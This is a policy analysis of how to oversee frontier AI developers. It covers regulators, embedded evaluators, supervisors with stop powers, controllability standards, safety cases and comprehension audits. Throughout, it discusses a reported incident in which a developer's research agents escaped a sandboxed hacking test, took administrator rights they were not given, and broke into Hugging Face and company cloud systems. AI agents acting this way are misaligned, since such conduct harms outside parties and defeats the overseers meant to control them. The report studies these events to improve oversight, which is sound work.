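| **Status, December 2026** | Proposal | Bills in committee | Proposal from 2023 | Powers in force | Operating, no powers of compulsion |
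| **Legal form** | Independent commission | Cabinet department | International consortium | EU executive body | Part of a government department |
| **What triggers jurisdiction** | 10²⁵ operations, benchmarks or a prohibited capability | 10²⁵ operations or a dangerous capability | Two computing thresholds | Sale in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The developer's consent |
| **Before training** | Licence | Charter and submitted plan | Ban or regulation, depending on size | Notification | None |
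| **Before release** | Application licence for products | Approval | Regulation above the lower threshold | No approval needed | Voluntary testing |
| **During operation** | Shutdown order | Order to disconnect, modify or disable | Emergency halt | Inspection, fines, withdrawal from the EU market | Advice |
| **Funding** | Company fees | Congress | Member governments | EU budget | UK government |
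| **Independence** | Staggered terms and limits on party membership | President can dismiss the secretary | Shared among governments | Independent of national governments | Answers to ministers |
| **Appeal** | US courts, under general law | US courts, under general law | Would depend on the treaty | EU courts | No orders to appeal against |
| **Reach abroad** | Little | Through agreements and export controls | Member countries | Any developer selling in the EU | By agreement |

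The three bodies that could stop an internal test do not yet exist. The European Commission has the strongest powers in force, but they mainly cover what companies sell in Europe. ControlAI's commission combines powers to intervene early with some protection from politicians, and would probably be the best starting point for the United States if Congress added incident reporting and a proper appeals process. But it would be a poor substitute for MAGIC if the main danger came from a developer in a country with no such regulator.

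### How each design might have handled the Hugging Face incident

Nobody can know how these bodies would have behaved. The analysis below assumes that each design was fully in force by the spring of 2026, that OpenAI's research model exceeded the computing thresholds, and that the company obeyed the rules as it understood them.

| Design | When the body would probably have learned of the escape | Could it have ordered the test to stop? |
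|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's regulator | Between 16 and 21 July, unless its inspectors noticed earlier | Yes |
| Department of AI, during the pause | The models could not legally have been trained | Yes |
| Department of AI, after the pause | Possibly May, if officials were watching the company's systems | Yes |
| MAGIC | May, if its own staff recognised the problem | Yes |
| European Commission | Within days of 20 July | No |
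| UK AISI | Between 16 and 21 July | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Soon after 20 July | Probably not |

ControlAI's regulator would have known about the research model before its training began, because OpenAI would have needed a licence. But OpenAI would have had no duty to report that its agents had reached the internet in May, and tracking chips would not have revealed it, because the agents ran on computers OpenAI was entitled to use.

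The regulator could still have saved a few days. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, a regulator with a list of licensed developers could have told each of them that afternoon to check its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face would already have been over, but OpenAI might have found the stolen credentials before its agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July.

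The Department of AI could have prevented the incident if the pause had begun before OpenAI trained the models. This is the clearest advantage of a pause, although it would also have prevented every harmless use of those models. After the pause, prevention would depend on how officials used their access to OpenAI's systems. They would have the right to read every log, but would also need enough staff to do so. ExploitGym might have helped more than the logs, because the department would be looking for capabilities such as skill at breaking into computers. A high score could have led officials to restrict the model before the attack.

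Under MAGIC, the consortium would have run the test in its own laboratories if the model was above the moratorium threshold. Its staff could have stopped the agents at once, as OpenAI's could, but they might have misread the same warning signs. Any delay would then have been the regulator's failure, and there would have been no higher body to notice it.

European officials would probably have received OpenAI's report after the news was public. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July and told the public the next day. The Commission might not have been entitled to a report on the unreleased research model, and its enforcement powers did not begin until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. With those powers, it could have asked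 OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from the European market, but that would not have stopped a test inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act would have given the commerce secretary power over internal use, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-in was serious but hardly a catastrophe, so a court might well have overturned an emergency order. A bill that allowed shutdowns only after a catastrophic incident would have helped even less. Legislators who want an agency to stop incidents like this one should give it a lesser power, such as a 72-hour hold that it can impose on weaker evidence.

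In most of these cases, the body has the power to stop the test but learns about it too late. Giving the order quickly is less of a problem, as the Commerce Department's sudden order to Anthropic in June suggests.

A better reporting rule would probably have helped more than a stronger power to shut systems down. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would require developers to promptly report the loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring. OpenAI's staff might not have described what they saw in May as a loss of control. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent reached the internet from a closed environment would have been harder to overlook, because staff would not have needed to understand why it had happened. A report on 27 May would have given the regulator more than six weeks before the attack.

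Such a rule would also produce many reports of harmless events, so the regulator would need staff who could identify the serious ones. An inspector stationed at OpenAI, as inspectors are at nuclear plants, could have heard about the 27 June alert the same day and asked what the agents were writing to each other. She would still have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed, and she would have needed the authority to stop the run or direct contact with someone who had it.

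## Supervisors and auditors inside AI companies

A company can also admit inspectors without waiting for a regulator. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies under voluntary agreements. These outsiders can examine systems and report what they find, but they cannot order a company to stop.

### The promise and the bargaining

On 12 September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have standing, employee-like access to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would also adopt the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To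 Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Testing a finished model can show that it will help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company reads its own alerts. An embedded evaluator could look up how long staff took to respond to each alert. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

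The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. People familiar with the talks told Reuters, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, although each had said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

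The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### METR at Anthropic

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with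 colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

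Anthropic does not pay METR. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic therefore can't pressure METR by withholding payment, but it chose METR and could presumably choose another evaluator next time.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is in a weaker position. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they have other significant business with. That rule seems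 sensible, and Anthropic's choice of Accenture appears to break it.

METR has since published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report. Checking what a company writes about its risks is a much smaller job than checking its daily practice, which six people may struggle to do. An executive at a security firm, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about the volume of material, but a small team can deter careless work if it chooses what to inspect and doesn't warn the company beforehand.

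METR has no power to halt anything. If it discovered that a training run was teaching a model to evade monitoring, it could warn managers and later publish its findings, but Anthropic could let the run finish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
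| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will have far less access than an employee, the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

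OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

Apollo's terms on redactions are better than this suggests. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

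The rule about conversations is more worrying. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An on-call engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that she let a run continue because nobody had explained an alert to her. No log would show this, so if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined. These agreements may therefore reveal a good deal about models but much less about who knew what, and the July investigation had the same gap.

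Staff may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

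Limited access can still produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could then fix them, but only OpenAI could decide whether to keep running its agents in the meantime.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies have copied bank supervision without the parts that make it work. A bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding her pay. She can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows which step comes next. As a last resort, she can freeze a product or block a dividend. She mostly uses the milder powers, but bankers take her warnings seriously because an order may follow.

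They would therefore turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor.

- All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the supervisors.
- A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.
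- The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss her.

Each company would also publish a map showing who holds these powers, who can override them, and who must be told about an override. A company could do this immediately and on its own, but the power to stop would need a contract.

The list of actions should also include letting a run continue after agents have got out of their sandbox. OpenAI never decided to let its agents out, so in July the supervisor would have had no such decision to block.

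The time limits also matter, and Rosenbacke and colleagues leave them open. Suppose the senior manager has one day and the board and the independent body have three days each. A concern raised on 27 June would have led to a ruling by 4 July, a week before the agents entered Hugging Face. A concern raised on 11 July would have led to a ruling on 18 July, five days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. In fast incidents, the supervisor must be able to stop the activity before arguing the case. Rosenbacke and colleagues provide for this with a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal.

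They would also have the supervisor record her decisions not to act, so that others can review them. If she had misread the June alert, the record would have helped her successors more than it would have helped Hugging Face.

### Credit Suisse, Boeing and Enron

NASA has a separate team check software on which astronauts' lives depend. The team is independent of the developers because it has its own experts, managers and budget. In three well-known failures, a checker either lacked one of these or had all three and still didn't act.

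FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, did not depend on Credit Suisse for its budget or leaders, though audit firms paid by the bank did some of the routine checking. According to its own later review, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that required action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. Yet it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA later asked for more powers, including the ability to fine banks.

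In this case, the supervisors stayed mostly independent of the bank but did not make proper use of the powers that came with that independence. Any supervisor has reason to hesitate before taking drastic action against a major bank, because doing so could start a panic. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure if ordering a stop could delay a release worth billions of dollars. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reviewing decisions not to act, which is aimed at this problem, but a review cannot give supervisors the courage to act.

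The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own engineers certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. These engineers lacked managerial and financial independence because Boeing selected, paid and managed them. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what mattered, so it lacked technical independence too. Two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers whom manufacturers choose for this work.

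OpenAI does not employ the assessors the way Boeing employed those engineers. But it has the right to approve them, which reverses the arrangement Congress adopted for aircraft, where the outside authority approves the company's choices.

Arthur Andersen lacked financial independence from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the firm took him off its Enron work after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and Andersen collapsed the following year.

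Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect audit firms and funded it through a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies. The AI supervisors' common fund would work similarly, and the consulting ban is close to what the evaluators request in their open letter. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform reduced the conflict of interest without removing it.

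| Checker | Who pays | Who controls the appointment | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINMA | Levy on financial firms | Swiss government | Yes, but it did not use its strongest powers |
| Boeing's certifying engineers | Boeing | Boeing, at the time | Could refuse approval, under pressure from managers |
| Arthur Andersen | Enron | Enron | Could refuse to approve the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic chose METR | None |
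| Proposed supervisor | Common fund | Independent body | Yes, for listed actions |

### The White House Accord and state audit rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 asks companies for four layers of checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company must

- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems,
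- have an internal team check that this monitoring works,
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's wording on hacking covers what happened at Hugging Face, and it reaches further than most AI law because it applies during training. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose both a friendly auditor and an easy test.

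The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord gives Clayton no power to penalize a company that dismisses its auditor. Consumer law may give the government more power, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public and has often done so over broken privacy promises.

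The accord has had some effect. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of honouring it, though the company might have made them anyway, since Altman had already promised more in September.

State law could turn such promises into duties. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further than either and proposes that developers also engage an independent evaluator who publishes a review. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar effort to write outside audits of AI developers into state law.

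Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would create a state register that auditors would have to join before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. The public could report auditors' misconduct to the state. The bill would not itself require developers to hire auditors, so its value depends on other laws that do.

SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits from people its AI harmed. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that did its job badly. The UN panel lists a similar design, called "regulatory markets", among its options. Certifiers might compete for developers' fees by being lenient, and a certificate that meant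 little would then make it harder for victims to sue.

State duties at least have an enforcer. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He used the phrase much more loosely than it is usually defined, and a court has not yet tested the claim. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which no embedded evaluator can do.

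### Contracts, expertise and rivals

A supervisor whose powers come from a contract can supervise only companies that sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They point out that bank supervision also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other, examined its members and could expel those that failed.

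Expulsion worked because a bank needed the other members, but AI developers don't need each other in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision instead. This pressure could work well on a small developer that rents its computers, but less well on Google, which owns its data centres and has plenty of cash. They conclude that lasting supervision will need a statute.

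In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow down. A law would address much of this concern if legislators did not simply copy Anthropic's existing arrangements. In particular, they would have to decide who chooses the evaluators.

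No law can make supervisors fully independent, because they depend on the company to show them its systems and often to explain them. Many people who can do the work have also worked for a developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, technical advice from outside the company, a waiting period before a supervisor can join its staff, and publication of every limit on the supervisor's access. These rules would help, but a long waiting period would put off good candidates unless the common fund paid them well. Moving supervisors between companies every few years would reduce the risk that they grow too close to one, but developers' fears about trade secrets would make this hard to negotiate.

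The third difficulty is that a stop applies to one company while its rivals carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as with many treaties. But in the United States, an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei's plan therefore includes a waiver, which only the government can grant.

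Some stops harm a company much less than others. Delaying a major release by three months could lose the company customers for years, whereas halting an internal hacking test for three days mostly delays some measurements. A developer could give a supervisor authority to stop internal tests without waiting for its rivals, and leave training and release to the joint contract.

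## How to specify and test whether control is achieved

A supervisor with the authority to stop an internal test has to decide when to stop it, and telling her to step in when agents are no longer under human control would not help her much. OpenAI's responders could have halted the ExploitGym run on 27 June, so in one sense the agents were under control that day. But they had gained administrator rights over an internal service on 26 June, and nobody took the service away from them until 5 July.

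A claim of control is too vague to test until someone has specified

- which system it covers, including its tools and permissions,
- which harm people are supposed to prevent,
- who can direct, limit or stop the system,
- how long they have before the harm is irreversible, and
- what test result would show that they cannot do it.

In June, OpenAI could have defended the claim "Our engineers can halt any run," but an outsider could not have learned anything useful from it about the week that followed. They would have needed a more specific claim, such as "Our engineers will halt a run within a day if an agent gains administrator rights it was not given." That claim would have turned out to be false.

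Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard for companies' public answers to questions about control. An answer should include a named owner, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that staff have used or have tested in front of an independent observer. They would accept an honest "we have not yet stopped anything". They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier safeguards are poor. They would rather know how many decisions changed after being challenged.

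### What the legal definitions measure

The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar introduced relies on a computing threshold and on descriptions of what an AI system can do. A developer can estimate the computing before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

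6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the bill's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator can compare the estimate with the developer's plans, and later with its computing records.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would fall below the threshold in a little over two years without becoming less capable. The official in charge could choose to correct for this through the bill's yearly adjustment.

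Defining superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields is closer to what the sponsors fear, but somebody has to choose the fields, the people to compare it with, and the margin. Suppose a regulator chooses 100 fields and a model outperforms the typical professional in 48 of them. An update that adds three more would make it illegal. If the regulator had chosen the best professionals for comparison, the model might be far below the limit. In either case, examiners can only test the model once it exists, and by then the developer may already have broken the law.

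| Definition | Before training | Once a model exists |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Developers can calculate it | Inspectors can check the records |
| Surpasses people in most fields | Developers can only forecast it | Examiners can test it after choosing the fields, people and margin |
| Can resist shutdown or deceive people | Developers can only forecast it | Examiners can test it, but the model may behave differently in tests |
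| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody can measure it | Nobody can test it directly and safely |

OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model reaches an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would identify the threshold partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so they could stop before the model is finished. But the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

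Making a definition easier to test can make it track the danger less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a researcher who doubted that red lines for automated AI research could work: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. This is a good reason to use concrete thresholds only to decide which systems deserve a closer look, since they can't show whether anyone controls those systems. A small agent that nobody watches may be under much less control than a very large model overseen by a well-trained team.

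### Standards for controllability and oversight

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give engineers a more direct specification in TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

Designers therefore have to identify the system's states. Each state should last long enough for someone to test it, qualified people should be able to observe it, and there should be a defined way of getting the system into it. Designers also sort the states into safe and unsafe, and count uncertain ones as unsafe. A system can fail and still be in a safe state. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the risk.

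A system is in an "out of control state" when it cannot receive instructions or cannot carry them out. OpenAI's agents were mostly not in this state in June, because staff could still have ended the run. ISO and IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but they don't specify who the controller is. The controller may be another machine, so a system could be controllable in this sense without any person involved.

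The document also covers the transfer of control from one controller to another, as when an automated car releases the steering and its driver takes over. Both sides may be uncertain, since the car may be unable to detect whether the driver is awake, and the driver may not know what the car was avoiding. The transfer also takes time and other resources. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 240 metres during an eight-second transfer. Stopping a system can also do harm, since an agent halted halfway through reorganising a database may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished.

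ISO and IEC provide for both verification and validation of controllability. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what people need in practice. A stop button that works whenever a tester presses it may pass verification but fail validation because the night staff can't tell when to press it.

ISO and IEC began work on the document in August 2021, well before companies used agents like those in the July incident, and published it in April 2024. Its approach suits machines with few enough states to list. For deep learning systems, ISO and IEC acknowledge that some states may always remain unidentified, because nobody can determine all the possible outputs in advance.

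The standards for human oversight are less settled. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The supporting standards were still incomplete when the EU postponed Article 14 in July 2026. ISO and IEC have worked on separate guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105. The finished European standard will be much more useful if it sets a time limit and a test for stopping a system than if it only requires providers to describe how someone would stop it.

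### Seven fields and five levels

Manheim and Homewood offer a simpler place to start, a form with seven fields that a company completes for each method of supervision:

1. the name of the method,
2. when it operates, and what type of control or oversight it is,
3. the risks it addresses,
4. what people do,
5. the conditions that make it workable,
6. the ways it can fail, and
7. how and when someone will review it.

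The conditions are easy to forget when a system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This assumes that someone is there to notice, which may no longer be true if the company starts using the car for deliveries.

They also propose a maturity model, adapted from one of Microsoft's, for rating how well a company supervises its AI.

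| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | It doesn't define the risks, measure its safeguards or publish how they work. Manheim and Homewood call any safeguards at this level "safety-washing" |
| 2 | It publicises safeguards based on a patchy view of the risks, and these do not address the most important ones |
| 3 | It correctly matches risks to safeguards in public, but has no full process that monitors all the important risks |
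| 4 | It publishes suitable safeguards and an analysis of the trade-offs, but only for some stages of development, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | It covers all appropriate risks, including those that other companies have disclosed in similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters for cases like the July incident. A company at level 4 might publish good documentation with each released model but nothing about how it supervised an internal hacking test. At level 5, outsiders could have examined OpenAI's arrangements before the test began.

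The model rates a company's process, which is easier to inspect than its results. Two companies at level 4 could differ greatly in how quickly they can stop an agent, and the seven fields don't include a time limit or a pass mark.

### Safety cases

Manheim and Homewood recognise that a list of safeguards does not show that they are sufficient. They want the developer to argue that they are, possibly in a safety case like those ControlAI would require. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments. British regulations require a safety case for each offshore oil installation, a rule that followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

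A safety case begins with a claim, such as "no agent in this training run will harm an outside system", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the sandbox will contain the agents, that monitoring will detect any escape, and that staff will stop the run in time. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if one fault can defeat all three, the true figure could be close to one in ten. Reviewers should therefore check especially carefully any claim that safeguards are independent. At OpenAI, for example, the service that supplied the agents with software also gave them a way to communicate and a route to the internet.

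OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that shapes how agents behave. OpenAI considers full safety cases a goal, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

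A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed process. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and staff have to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the argument.

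The individual vetoes improve on a committee in which nobody clearly has the right to refuse, but everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI. The automatic pause probably would not have helped on 27 June either, since staff did respond to the alert. The dissent report might have helped more if its author had asked what the team knew about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI implemented it fully. That seems fair, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has fully implemented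 it unless they can read the safety cases and the dissent reports.

### Testing whether people understand

Safety cases often assume that staff will understand what they see. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test this assumption. They focus on AI research, which AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. For example, Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, under a definition in which a person supervises the work and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do both without understanding the work.

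An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it before telling the team. She then calls in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer her questions. At least one of them has to give an adequate answer for every important aspect of the work.

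They need to understand the design, the software and the process they followed thoroughly, and to know the results well. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can, so the audit is feasible even for deep learning.

The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. If it fails, the company must pause the release or internal use of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release systems. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal.

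Auditors can check only a sample. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 90 audits if the failure rate is 5%, and 459 if it is 1%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but can easily miss one dangerous gap. Bodkin and colleagues also propose that auditors select some of the work because it looks risky.

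In an analysis of changes to public AI software projects, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines of code fell between early 2024 and mid-2026. It fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but does not prove it, because the code may have improved or software may have made the routine comments instead.

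No company has piloted these audits, and the grading criteria are untested. Teams might cram, so the notice is short. They might also fear punishment, so Bodkin and colleagues want companies to bar the results from affecting individual performance reviews. The method could also be useful beyond research. For example, an auditor could show on-call staff an alert and ask what the agents are doing, why it might matter, and what would change their minds, which might have been the most valuable question to ask on 27 June.

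### Time to build and time to check

Even people who could understand a system need enough time to examine it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first is how long the models took to build, from the start of training until they were ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They call the second figure "time to check" rather than time to understand, because a review can end while important questions remain.

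Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation and starts the next as soon as the last is ready. It has one team to check them, which needs six months per generation. The team starts on the first generation in month 4 and finishes in month 10. It finishes the fourth in month 28, when the company completes the seventh.

A second team would stop the delay from growing, but the company would still complete the second generation in month 8, two months before anyone had finished checking the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this review debt, meaning that a developer goes ahead with a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the problems and changes found in the previous one.

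They don't think there is a particular ratio between the two figures at which people lose control, because a review's length doesn't show how good it is. Each developer should instead publish a rule in advance about what must be complete before the next major step, such as certain evaluations and the review of any serious incidents. Medical researchers similarly decide before a trial what will count as success, so that they can't change the criteria to fit the result.

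A developer could publish its figures and its rule now, without anyone's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make a pause binding through the joint contract that would give supervisors their power to stop.

### A worked specification

In this invented example, a company runs an online shop and uses 12 copies of a coding agent to fix faults in the shop's software. The agents can release their changes without approval. The company worries that an agent will alter customers' orders, which the agents have no reason to touch. Engineers can reverse a change to an order if they begin within 60 minutes, after which the original records are gone.

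| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Emergency halt of all coding agents |
| Time and type | During operation; human control |
| Risk addressed | An agent alters customers' orders outside its assigned task |
| Human involvement | The on-call engineer receives an alert and can halt every agent without asking a manager |
| Conditions | The alert covers all order records; the halt command reaches every copy; original records survive for 60 minutes |
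| Ways it can fail | The engineer is asleep or misreads the alert; a copy runs where the command does not reach it; false alarms have made her careless |
| Review | An unannounced drill every month, and another whenever the agents receive a new model or permission |

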